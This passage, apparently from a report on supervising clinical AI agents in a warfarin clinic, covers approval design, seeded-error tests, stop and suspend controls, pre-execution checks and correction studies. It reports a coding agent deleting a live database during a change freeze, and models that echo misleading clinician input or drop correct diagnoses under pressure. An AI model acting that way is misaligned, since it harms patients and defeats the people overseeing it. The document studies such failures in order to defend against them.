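The follow-up line is there because of the travelling patient. Under the proposal in Liu and Liu's paper on recoverability, the obligation to test would stay open after the agent closes its own task, with a deadline, an owner and a second way to reach the patient.

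Pan and colleagues propose closer oversight whenever a patient is unstable or the data are incomplete. This is sensible, but an agent often can't tell that its data are incomplete. The warfarin agent's medication list may be incomplete for any patient, so the clinic should assume that it is until someone has asked the patient.

The scope of practice states what the agent is permitted to do, and a safety case explains why. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate as intended in a defined environment. Liu and Liu's version, the autonomy safety case, ties the agent's authority to evidence from the specific deployment and lists the remaining risks. A vendor's results from another hospital are therefore only a starting point, because the two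 hospitals may differ in, for example, whether they import outside prescriptions.

For the rebooked tests, the clinic could start at A2 and have pharmacists approve each move. Suppose they review 300 moves and find none harmful. A common rule of thumb puts the upper 95 per cent limit on the true rate of harmful moves at 3 divided by the number of cases, here 1 per cent. At 20 moves a day, that still allows one harmful move a week. The limit holds only if the pharmacists would have noticed every harmful move. If they catch only 70 per cent of harmful moves, it rises to about 1.4 per cent.

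Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals also starts with human review, which covers the first 250 renewals in each drug class, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. The American Medical Association took a broadly similar position in October, as Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*.

### What the reviewer sees and can do

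On 24 November, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published draft legislation that defines meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises it. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific individual before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft also rules out five weaker arrangements:

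- spot checks on some outputs but not others
- checks that take place once the patient already has the output
- confirmation only that the software worked, or that a form has no gaps
- opt-out designs, in which an output takes effect by default and a clinician has to step in to prevent it
- review by someone whose queue is too long, or whose time or information is too limited, to judge the case at hand

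The text may change or never become law, but it is already a useful checklist, because a hospital could report any of the five as human oversight and many readers would accept the claim.

The screen that misled the pharmacist in the INR 3.6 session would fail the last item. It showed "INR 3.6, no interacting drugs", followed by the proposed dose. A better screen would put the unexplained fact first: "INR 3.6 after seven results between 2.1 and 2.9. No cause found. The medication list covers this hospital only, and nobody has asked the patient about new medicines." The patient's phone number would come next, then the proposed order, the options the agent rejected and the exact message the patient would receive.

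Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, similarly suggests that the agent prepare packages of low-risk work with links to the sources, and that the software deliberately slow the clinician down at high-risk steps. Pan and colleagues would also reserve forced pauses for high-risk decisions, because clinicians stop noticing safeguards that interrupt them all day.

A box labelled "I have reviewed this recommendation" takes one click and is little evidence of a review. Pan and colleagues prefer fields that prompt for clinical specifics. Before releasing a dose change after an unexplained INR, the pharmacist might have to choose between "asked, no new medicines", "asked, new medicine found" and "could not reach the patient". The clinic has to make the third answer acceptable, perhaps by pairing it with a repeat test in three days, or busy staff will learn to choose the first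 even when they haven't reached the patient.

The timing of oversight within the session also matters. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review that covers agents, argues for placing human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions instead of adding it as a nominal final check. In the warfarin clinic, someone could ask about new medicines before the agent calculates a dose. The agent could then take the answer into account in its proposal, and the pharmacist wouldn't have to challenge a finished plan.

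Refusing should take no more effort than accepting. If accepting takes one click and refusing requires a typed paragraph, a pharmacist who reviews forty proposals an hour has a reason to accept each one. For most refusals, choosing from a short list of reasons is enough. The clinic also has to decide what happens to the patient after a refusal. If the refused proposal simply disappears, a patient with an INR of 3.6 is left without a plan, and a pharmacist who knows this may accept a mediocre dose to be safe. The refusal should put the patient on the pharmacist's own worklist with a deadline. A proposal that nobody has opened should never be approved automatically when time runs out.

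Pressure can also come from managers. Utah's draft would forbid hospitals from requiring anyone to use an AI tool as a condition of employment or payment. That would protect a pharmacist who avoids the tool, but a manager could still discourage refusals by asking about them every week.

### Whether the reviewer should judge first

One way to limit automation bias is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the opposite order. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the clinician's. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group could see the AI's analysis from the start. The 43 in the clinician-first group wrote their answers using ordinary reference sources,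 gave them to the AI, and then kept or revised them.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources (the clinician-first group's initial answers) | 75% |
| Clinician first, after seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |

The AI-first group did 3.0 percentage points better than the group that used the other order (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which a clinician would act on, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better (1.1 to 16).

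So judging first did not produce better answers in this trial, and may have produced worse ones. But the AI working alone scored about as well as either group, and when advice is that good, people do well by following it early. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order helps people catch a wrong answer. In the clinician-first group, scores on the parts a clinician would act on rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The same count is impossible for the AI-first group, because its members never recorded their initial judgments. Having pharmacists judge first would give a hospital that record, which may be the best reason to do it if the hospital wants to know how its agent affects their decisions.

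The trial also found that the clinician's answers sometimes influenced the AI's, even when its instructions told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48 per cent of clinician-first cases, compared with 3 per cent of AI-first cases. A second opinion is less useful when whoever gives it has seen the first. The warfarin clinic can avoid this by having the agent calculate and store its dose before the pharmacist enters one, and displaying the two side by side only after both are recorded.

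Judging a case before consulting the AI may take longer. The clinician-first group averaged 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group 631, but the difference could be due to chance. Six participants, all in the clinician-first group, did not follow the procedure in every case. Some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answers. This suggests that some people will skip the extra step if the software lets them. Without their cases, the group's average rose to 723 seconds.

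A reasonable compromise is for the clinic to require pharmacists to decide on a dose before seeing the agent's when the INR is unexplained, and in a random sample of other cases. This may also have a legal advantage. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in *Nature Health* in which about 75 per cent of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who read a scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

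### Cues that direct attention

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their study, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the recommendations either alone or with a two-part cue. The first part reported ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, to give physicians realistic expectations from the start. The second rated the accuracy of each recommendation with a number and a red, amber or green light, based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

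The group with the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cue's two parts, a general accuracy figure and a case-specific light, always appeared together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The light seems more likely to have caused the difference, since a physician can't tell from a general accuracy figure which of the six recommendations to doubt. The result is a difference in average scores, so it doesn't show what share of the planted errors physicians caught with and without the cue.

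The light gives new information as well as a reminder to be careful, so its usefulness depends on how good that information is. If three models read the same incomplete medication list, they might all rate the plan for the patient with an INR of 3.6 as sound. The green light would then make the pharmacist less likely to phone. For errors of this kind, a cue based on missing information would work better, such as an amber light whenever an INR is unexplained and nobody has asked about new medicines. The two kinds of cue can share a screen, but the clinic should test each against the errors it is meant to reveal.

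### How much time approval takes

If each of the 120 daily proposals needs three minutes, review takes six hours. If the clinic allows one hour, the pharmacist has 30 seconds per proposal, which is long enough to compare a dose with the recent results but not to open another record or phone anyone. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' study averaged more than ten minutes per case. At that pace, 120 cases would take 21 hours, though the study's diagnostic cases were much harder than most warfarin dosing decisions.

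Good screen design can't make up for a shortage this large. The clinic can add pharmacists, send fewer proposals to the queue, or let some actions go through without approval. Suppose 80 of the 120 proposals continue the current dose and meet the conditions for A3. Reviewing the remaining 40 at three minutes each takes two hours. If the clinic still allows only one hour, that leaves 90 seconds for each, or three minutes for 20 of them.

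The clinic should set the levels on clinical grounds first and then work out the staffing. Otherwise, the hospital may start with the hour and move actions to A3 until the rest fit into it. The clinic should also set a daily limit on proposals per reviewer. When the queue reaches that limit, the agent stops drafting and staff handle the remaining patients in the usual way. This is slower, but it avoids approvals that nobody had time to consider.

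The American health insurer Cigna is an example of what happens without such a limit. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the company had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, as quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Fifty denials took ten seconds. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

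Members of Cigna's health plans then sued in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley alleged that the company relied on an algorithm called PxDx instead of the "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims that state rules require. Cigna called the suit "highly questionable" and said it used the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay physicians faster.

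The Cigna system rejected payments and did not set doses, so the case can't be used to estimate how often hurried clinical approvals go wrong. But a doctor had signed off on the denials, and a record of signatures alone would have looked like complete human oversight. The company's own figures for time per case showed how brief the reviews were, and the plaintiffs could use those figures against it. At 1.2 seconds each, a pharmacist would clear the day's 120 warfarin proposals in under two and a half minutes.

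### Testing the step with seeded errors

The clinic has to test its reviewers directly to find out how many errors they catch. It can do this with seeded errors, which are known mistakes that testers place in a reviewer's queue and the software blocks from reaching a patient. Staff could take an old session, change the dose or hide a new medicine, and attach the result to a fictional patient. Someone has to confirm that the block works even when the pharmacist clicks "accept". The fictional patient also needs a phone number that a colleague answers, because reviewers can discover some errors only by calling the patient.

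Suppose the clinic seeds two errors a day for 20 working days, and its reviewers catch 28 of the 40. The catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 55 to 82 per cent. If 2 per cent of the agent's 120 daily proposals are harmful, the number that still pass each day is

120 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.72

or about 180 over 250 working days. At the two ends of the interval, the daily figure is 0.4 or 1.1. The 2 per cent is an assumption here. Seeded errors measure only the reviewers, so a clinic needs a separate estimate of how often the agent is wrong, for instance from an unhurried second review of a random sample.

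The overall catch rate can hide a much lower rate for one kind of error. Suppose 20 of the seeded errors were visible on the approval screen, such as a dose ten times too high, and reviewers caught 19. The other 20 required a phone call or a look at another record, and reviewers caught 9. If the agent's real errors are mostly of the second kind, reviewers would approve about 1.3 harmful proposals a day instead of 0.7. The clinic should choose seeded errors that match those it has found in practice, and report the catch rate for each kind.

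The tests probably overestimate how well reviewers catch harmful proposals. Adding two seeded errors a day raises the number of harmful proposals in the queue from 2.4 to 4.4, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. Staff who know about the tests may also look harder. Testing them secretly would be unfair, so the clinic should tell its pharmacists that some proposals are seeded errors, but not which ones.

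Small numbers limit what the clinic can conclude. If four pharmacists share the 40 errors and one catches 7 of 10, the confidence interval runs from about 40 to 89 per cent, which is too wide to rank staff by. Comparisons between screen designs have the same problem. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 errors with the old screen and 34 of 40 with a new one, the improvement is 15 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from about −3 to 33. The clinic would need several more months of data to be reasonably sure that the new screen was better.

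Seeded errors also can't be used to measure how many good proposals reviewers wrongly refuse or make worse. To find that out, a second pharmacist has to assess a sample of refused and changed proposals without knowing what the first one decided.

### How refusal rates and viewing times mislead

Refusal rates and viewing times are poor measures of whether approval works, but hospitals will be tempted to use them instead because the log already records both. Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring how often clinicians override or bypass a system, and sudden changes in these figures are worth investigating.

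If the refusal rate falls from 8 per cent to 3 per cent over six months, the agent may have improved, or the pharmacists may have stopped checking. A drop in the catch rate from 70 per cent to 40 per cent over the same period suggests that they have stopped checking, while a catch rate still at 70 per cent suggests that the agent has improved.

The refusal rate can also change when the reviewers and the agent behave as before. If pharmacists refuse 4 of 120 proposals a day, the rate is 3.3 per cent. If the clinic then moves 80 routine proposals to A3 and the pharmacists refuse the same 4 of the remaining 40, the rate rises to 10 per cent. A manager who hasn't heard about the move might conclude that the agent had got worse or that the pharmacists had become more careful.

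An average viewing time of 30 seconds is just as ambiguous. A pharmacist who reviews 120 proposals in an hour could spend 30 seconds on each, or 10 seconds on each of 110 easy ones and more than four minutes on each of the 10 that look odd. The second pattern is probably better if the pharmacist has picked the right ten. The clinic should therefore look separately at the time spent on proposals with an unexplained INR. Setting a minimum time for every proposal would make the log less informative, because if the release button stays grey for 30 seconds, every proposal will show at least 30 seconds of viewing.

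## Stopping, correcting and reversing an agent's actions

Even with a well-designed approval step, reviewers will miss some errors, and the agent will take actions at A3 without asking anyone. In both cases, staff can protect the patient only by intervening in time.

### Whether there is time to intervene

To prevent harm, a person has to notice the action, understand what is wrong with it, decide what to do and then do it. All four steps have to fit into the time available:

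*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *T*

*T* is the time between the agent's action and the last moment at which anyone could still prevent the harm.

Suppose two agents at the same hospital each make a mistake on Monday evening. Each has a perfect log, and a reviewer opens both logs at nine on Tuesday morning.

At 17:00, the warfarin agent doubles a patient's dose from 5 mg to 10 mg a day and sends the message. The patient takes 10 mg that evening. The reviewer sees the error within minutes, and a pharmacist works out a new plan and reaches the patient by 10:00 the next day, 17 hours after the order. Warfarin slows the production of clotting factors, but the factors already in the blood last for days, so a single doubled dose has had little effect yet. If doubled doses would become dangerous for this patient after three days, *T* is about 72 hours. The pharmacist can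 lower the next dose and bring forward the blood test.

At 18:00, a nurse gave a patient 28 units of rapid-acting insulin with the evening meal because the insulin agent's order said 28 instead of 8. Rapid-acting insulin starts to work within about 15 minutes, is strongest after one to two hours and has largely worn off after five. *T* is therefore about an hour. By nine the next morning, either the night staff have noticed and treated the low blood sugar, or the patient may have had a seizure or worse. The reviewer can prevent a repeat dose, but it is too late to do anything about the first.

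A better log would have made little difference to either patient, because it shortens only the time needed to understand the error, which was a few minutes in both cases. In the warfarin case, noticing the error took 16 of the 17 hours. The safety margin in that case is also smaller than it looks. If the agent makes the same mistake on a Friday and the clinic is closed for the weekend, the pharmacist reaches the patient after 65 hours and three doubled doses. If Monday is a public holiday, the delay is 89 hours, which is too late.

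The hospital can notice mistakes sooner, for example with an alert whenever an agent raises a dose by more than a fifth. It can also delay the agent's action or check it beforehand. For the insulin dose, only a check before the injection or an alert within the hour would have helped.

How well people can stop, correct or reverse an agent's actions depends on how the hospital sets up the agent as well as on the model. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 failures from two general databases of AI incidents and found that what people could see, stop or undo depended heavily on how much the agent did between points of human involvement. In one case from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a business's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. The databases contain incidents that became public,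 so they show how interventions fail but not how often.

### Holding, cancelling, vetoing and suspending

Interruptibility is another of the ten principles for managing agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It means people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent can't tamper with the controls. The controls must work independently of the agent's reasoning. A stop button that only sends the model a request to stop would not qualify, because the model could misread or ignore it. The principle also calls for graded steps between slowing an agent down and shutting it off.

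The table applies six means of intervention to the warfarin clinic. The times are rough estimates.

| Means | Who can use it | How fast it works | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an action for a set period | The clinic sets the period; any pharmacist can extend it | At once, since the action has not happened yet | A patient who is waiting, and perhaps a late dose |
| Cancel an order | Pharmacist or prescriber | Seconds in the EHR | Messages already sent, tablets already taken, and no current order |
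| Veto by rule | Software, under rules that a committee owns | Under a second | A patient without a plan, unless the veto also alerts someone |
| Escalate to a person | The agent, other software or any member of staff | As fast as that person responds | An open case that needs an owner and a deadline |
| Narrow the agent's permissions | Clinic lead, with the IT department | Minutes to hours, and only for later actions | Actions already in the queue, and more work for reviewers |
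| Suspend the agent | A named person on call, or the vendor | Seconds, if the switch reaches every system | Half-finished sessions, and a day's work for staff |

A hold is the only one of the six that gives people more time, because it delays the effect. But a 30-minute hold that starts at 17:00 achieves nothing if the pharmacist goes home then, so the clinic should count only staffed hours toward the hold. It also shouldn't treat an expired hold as approval, since Utah's draft law rejects that kind of opt-out design. A long hold can itself cause harm if it delays insulin due with a meal.

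Cancelling an order changes the chart but not what the patient believes. If the agent has already told the patient to take 10 mg, the pharmacist has to cancel the order, write a new one and correct the message. Relying only on a second message is risky, because the patient may read the two in the wrong order or miss the later one. For a dose change, someone should phone the patient and have them repeat the new dose.

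A rule-based veto is fast enough for insulin dosing, but it stops only errors that someone foresaw. Escalation to a person can deal with unforeseen errors if the right person answers, so the clinic has to name a second person and set a time after which an unanswered case goes to them.

When a fault affects only one kind of action, the clinic can narrow the agent's permissions. If the agent's messages are unreliable but its test bookings are fine, the clinic can remove its permission to send messages and let it keep booking tests. Somebody also has to empty the queue of messages the agent had already prepared.

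Suspending an agent mid-session can do harm. Suppose the agent has ordered a dose of 4.5 mg and someone suspends it before it messages the patient. The chart then shows 4.5 mg while the patient keeps taking 5 mg, and the next doctor to read the chart will assume that the lower dose produced the next INR. The EU's AI Act requires a stop that halts the system "in a safe state", but *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that such laws rarely specify what that means. In the warfarin clinic, it could mean that the software either completes both the order and the message or withdraws both. Even if nobody was reading the log live, staff can search it afterwards for every session that was open at the moment of suspension.

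Perez also warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. A vendor might switch off the model while the hospital's messaging system keeps sending the forty messages it had already received. The Singapore document makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects as well as halting it. At a hospital, one department may control orders and another messages, so the clinic needs a list of who can undo what, with phone numbers. It should also rehearse suspending the agent.

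Some interventions can end automatically. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes interruptions that last until a set time or until the situation changes, such as a driver taking over from the car until the end of a construction site. A pharmacist could take over one patient's dosing during a course of antibiotics. Ending the takeover on a condition is safer here than ending it on a date, because the INR may still be unstable after ten days. The agent could instead resume after two INR results in range.

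### Who presses the button

A working stop control doesn't help if nobody uses it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Pressing it required no permission or expertise, whereas a person who notices a problem in a clinic may have to guess whether it is serious and whether they are allowed to act.

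Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the technical means to stop the system were mostly missing in incidents involving agentic systems, while legal or institutional authority was mostly missing in those involving informational and economic harms. The 80 per cent probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems, since an agent stopped early is less likely to cause an incident worth recording.

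Stopping an agent without good reason also has drawbacks. If suspending the warfarin agent gives colleagues 120 patients to dose by hand, a junior pharmacist with a vague suspicion will hesitate. The clinic can make this less likely by offering smaller stops. Any member of staff could pause the agent for one patient, any pharmacist could pause one kind of action, and the lead pharmacist or a deputy on call could suspend the whole agent. Managers should thank people for false alarms, or at least not ask them to justify each one.

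Someone must also be responsible for restarting the agent. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that none gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The clinic has to write its own procedure for this, including who confirms that the fault is gone and who handles the sessions that the stop interrupted.

### ClinGuard and checks before execution

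The insulin case suggests checking actions before they happen and can cause harm. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from October that does this with software separate from the agent. The agent can only propose an action. The software compares the proposal with a saved copy of the relevant chart data and with the hospital's written rules, then approves it, returns it for revision, vetoes it or escalates it to a person.

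ClinGuard runs its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. It checks whether the agent has permission to see the data and take the action, whether each claim points to a source, and whether the action meets the hospital's policies. It then checks that the proposal is complete, consistent, and has a named human owner and any required signature. High-risk clinical orders stay as drafts until a clinician signs them. If the software can't establish a fact that a rule depends on, it must escalate the proposal or ask for a revision instead of approving it.

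ClinGuard can also intervene later by retrying or rolling back a reversible step that failed, automatically lowering the agent's autonomy when problems accumulate, or shutting down one type of work with a kill switch. If it can't verify its rules or write to its own log, it doesn't authorise any actions.

Wu and colleagues tested a prototype on placing patients in nursing facilities after a hospital stay. They took 300 proposals, 200 based on synthetic patients and 100 on records from MIMIC-IV, and introduced five kinds of fault into each. For example, one fault removed a required document, and another marked a half-finished step as complete. They counted a fault as caught only if the relevant check fired on the altered proposal and not on the original.

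ClinGuard caught 91.1 per cent of the 1,000 faults in the synthetic set and 87.4 per cent of the 500 in the MIMIC-IV set. In the synthetic set, it caught 99 to 100 per cent of four kinds of fault but only 56.5 per cent of missing prerequisites. That low figure is partly an artefact, because every original proposal already lacked a required form, so the check often fired on both the original and the faulty version. The checks and record-keeping took about a tenth of a second in a transaction of more than twenty seconds, and the kill switch took 0.13 milliseconds.

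These results show that the mechanism works on faults it was built to find. The team derived the faults from ClinGuard's own checks rather than from real incidents, and acknowledges that it still needs an independent set. No proposal in the test reached approval, partly because the records lacked necessary documents, so the test provides little evidence of how often ClinGuard would let good proposals through. The team has not built the connection that would write orders into a commercial record system or started its planned trial at Duke. Three members of the team have applied for a patent on the methods.

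The switch works in 0.13 milliseconds, but a person must first decide to press it, which takes minutes or hours. The checks can also catch only the problems their rules cover. For the patient with an INR of 3.6, a check for sources would have passed "no interacting drugs" because the statement came from the hospital's medication list. A rule requiring a recorded question about new medicines after any unexplained INR above 3.5 would have blocked the plan. ClinGuard could enforce such a rule in milliseconds, but someone at the clinic would have to think of it first.

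ClinGuard's check for outdated data would be useful even without new rules. Suppose a nurse adds the antibiotic to the chart after the agent has drafted its plan but before the pharmacist releases it. If the software compares the saved data with the current chart at release, it can detect the change and return the plan to the agent.

### Whether staff can take the work back

A system that authorises nothing when it fails is safe only if people can do the work in the meantime. Suppose a clinic has 120 warfarin patients to dose in a day and one pharmacist working eight hours. At six minutes per patient, dosing by hand would take 12 hours. If 80 of the patients have results in range, the pharmacist could spend one minute on each of them and six on each of the other 40, which would take five hours and 20 minutes. But one minute is too short to phone a patient and ask about new medicines, so the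 clinic would be accepting a known risk for the day. The clinic also needs a list of the patients due, stored where staff can still open it when the agent is down.

Staff may also have lost the skill to work without AI. The only direct study of this that Sánchez found is the colonoscopy comparison described earlier. It covered 1,443 unassisted examinations by 19 experienced doctors in Poland, in the three months before and the three months after AI became routine. The rate at which they found growths fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the drop, experienced people can lose skill within months.

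Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues recount the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco. The pilots relied on the automatic throttle to maintain speed and did not realise they had set it wrongly. Airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand in easy conditions, and the European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years. When pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, their rule is to reduce it step by step or switch it off.

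Ong and colleagues suggest similar measures for medicine, including a minimum amount of practice without AI, simulations in which the AI fails, and unannounced breaks from it. The measures come from another industry, and the article reports no trial of them in clinics, but they are easy to try. Each pharmacist in the warfarin clinic could dose ten patients a week by hand while the agent calculates its own doses without showing them. The software could then flag large differences before any order goes out, so that practice doesn't put patients at risk.

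This kind of practice assumes that the pharmacist once had the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes losing a skill from never developing it, and from learning it wrongly by picking up the AI's errors. A pharmacist who joins the clinic after the agent may never have managed an unstable INR alone. That pharmacist first needs to practise dosing under supervision without the agent, and shouldn't be the only one on duty when someone suspends it.

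### Rejecting an action and correcting it

The person intervening often wants the agent to continue correctly, rather than to stop it or do its work themselves. Many approval screens offer only a reject button, which signals that something is wrong with the proposal but not what.

Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters in a second part of the ClinTraj study. They took the first error in a trajectory, kept everything up to that point the same, and let the AI system continue under four conditions: no feedback, only an instruction to reconsider because its decision had not been accepted, a structured correction, and the same correction in ordinary prose. The correction stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reason. People with clinical backgrounds then rated the system's next two decisions after each of 150 such errors, without knowing which feedback it had received.

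| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next decision | New potentially unsafe problem within two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with clinical content | 73.6% | 30.2% |

About a quarter of the errors disappeared even without feedback, presumably because new results arrived or the system revised its output anyway. Rejection alone added less than one percentage point. The correction worked equally well when written as prose (72.6 per cent), so a pharmacist doesn't need a special form for it.

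More surprisingly, new problems unrelated to the original error followed corrections 10.5 percentage points more often than bare rejections (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Correction was still much better overall. After a correction, the next decision avoided the old error, was clinically defensible and contained no potentially unsafe element in 56.0 per cent of cases, compared with 15.0 per cent after a rejection. But over two decisions, only 39.6 per cent of corrected cases ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem.

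Chen and colleagues think that the system keeps reasoning from a correction written for the facts on the day of the error, even after new results arrive a day later. In support of this, claims without backing in the current evidence accounted for 21 per cent of the new unsafe problems after corrections, compared with 13 per cent after rejections.

That explains only roughly a third of the difference. Applying those shares to the overall rates gives about 6 unsupported-claim problems per 100 corrected cases and fewer than 3 per 100 rejected ones. The rest may arise because a system that accepts a correction changes its plan, and the changed plan contains new tests and treatments that can be wrong. Bad corrections explain little, since the raters judged that only 9 per cent of the corrections introduced a risk of their own.

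The corrections came from a model, not from clinicians at work, and the raters considered 72 per cent of them clinically valid. The raters confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases. The results were similar in those 84 cases, where corrections were 54 points better than rejections at resolving the error but 11 points worse at avoiding new problems.

A correction should state when it stops applying. In the warfarin clinic, a pharmacist might write on Monday, "Patient is taking an interacting antibiotic. Reduce to 4 mg and test in three days." That is right at the time, but if the antibiotic ends on Friday and the agent keeps the dose at 4 mg because of the note, the patient's INR may fall too low, making a clot more likely. The pharmacist should therefore add, "Until the antibiotic ends on Friday, then reassess the dose." The clinic could also require a pharmacist to approve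 the agent's next two proposals for that patient after any correction, even if they would normally go through at A3.

### When the clinician's correction is wrong

An agent that readily accepts good corrections may also accept bad ones. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published diagnostic cases. Each model received a case alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, or with misleading input that left out the correct diagnosis. The models were instructed to do their own analysis.

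With expert input, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Part of that gain came from copying the expert's list, which contained the correct diagnosis. With misleading input, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for one configuration of Gemini 3 Pro.

The misleading input also included harmful next steps, which clinicians graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 per cent of the potentially fatal steps at least once in its 20 runs per case. Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1 per cent. A pharmacist who mentions a bad idea to a model like GPT-4o may get it back as a recommendation and mistake it for independent support.

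Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis every time the clinician argued for it, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis 97.0 per cent of the time when the clinician made a plausible but wrong argument. GPT-5 with extended reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis only 6 to 7 per cent of the time, but accepted only 26 to 28 per cent of valid corrections. Most of the models accepted valid corrections more often than they abandoned correct diagnoses, but those that resisted bad arguments often resisted good ones too.

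Newer models have replaced these, and the clinic can't assume that its agent behaves like any of them. The clinic can test its agent by giving it old cases with corrections, some right and some wrong, and counting how often it accepts each kind. It should repeat the test after every model update, since the balance between accepting right and wrong corrections differed even between reasoning settings of the same model.

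A model that keeps returning to its original recommendation can interfere with corrections, but it should never be able to prevent a stop. If a pharmacist cancels an order, the software has to cancel it regardless of the model's output. If the pharmacist enters a different dose, the agent should leave that dose in place and show any conflicting recommendation, so that the pharmacist can reconsider or ask a colleague.

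Clinicians can also reduce the harm from their own mistakes by saying how sure they are. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, misleading input cut the share of cases in which GPT-5 without extended reasoning listed the correct diagnosis from 75.5 to 65.1 per cent. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning closed that gap without losing the benefit of expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. A pharmacist's correction could still distinguish "the patient confirmed by phone that they started an antibiotic on Saturday" from "possibly a new medicine, not confirmed", because the agent should change the dose in the first case and ask a question in the second.

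## Reviewing logged sessions after the fact

Staff can stop or correct only errors that someone notices. If a pharmacist approves a wrong dose without noticing, the session log may contain the only sign of the mistake. To review sessions after the agent has acted, the warfarin clinic would define harm, sample sessions, have people rate them, estimate the rate of harm across all sessions, and act on the result.

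Hospitals may rarely review logged sessions. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. Yesil doesn't name the review's authors or journal, so the claim is hard to check. The hospitals may also have had mechanisms that the studies didn't report, since papers about building a tool often stop at its launch. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, up to 22 per cent of all deployments could still have continuing oversight, at 95 per cent confidence.

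### Defining harm and rating sessions

The clinic should define harm before raters review any sessions, or each rater will apply a different standard. The 0-to-3 scale that Chen and colleagues used in ClinTraj is a good starting point. They split each decision into parts, such as individual tests, treatments and factual claims, and rated every part for potential harm and clinical validity. Each decision received the worst rating given to any of its parts on each scale, so harmless recommendations could not offset a dangerous one. They kept the scales separate because an unjustified test may be unacceptable but harmless, while a defensible treatment may carry a moderate risk.

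For the warfarin clinic, the levels might be:

- 0: no foreseeable harm.
- 1: inconvenience, such as an unnecessary blood test.
- 2: a plan likely to leave the INR out of range for a week or more without a test.
- 3: a plan that could plausibly lead to a major bleed or a stroke.

A session counts as harmful if it is rated level 2 or above. The definition covers foreseeable harm, whether or not it occurred, because most wrong doses cause no bleed and a clinic that counted only bleeds might wait years for enough cases to learn from.

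Two pharmacists who had no part in the session should rate it independently, without knowing whether their colleague in the session accepted the proposal, and a third should settle large differences. Relying on one rater is risky. In the review of Penda Health's records, a single reviewer contributed more than a quarter of the major concerns. But if each rating takes ten minutes, rating 250 sessions twice takes 83 hours, about half of one person's working month, so the clinic needs to know how many sessions are enough.

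### How many sessions to review

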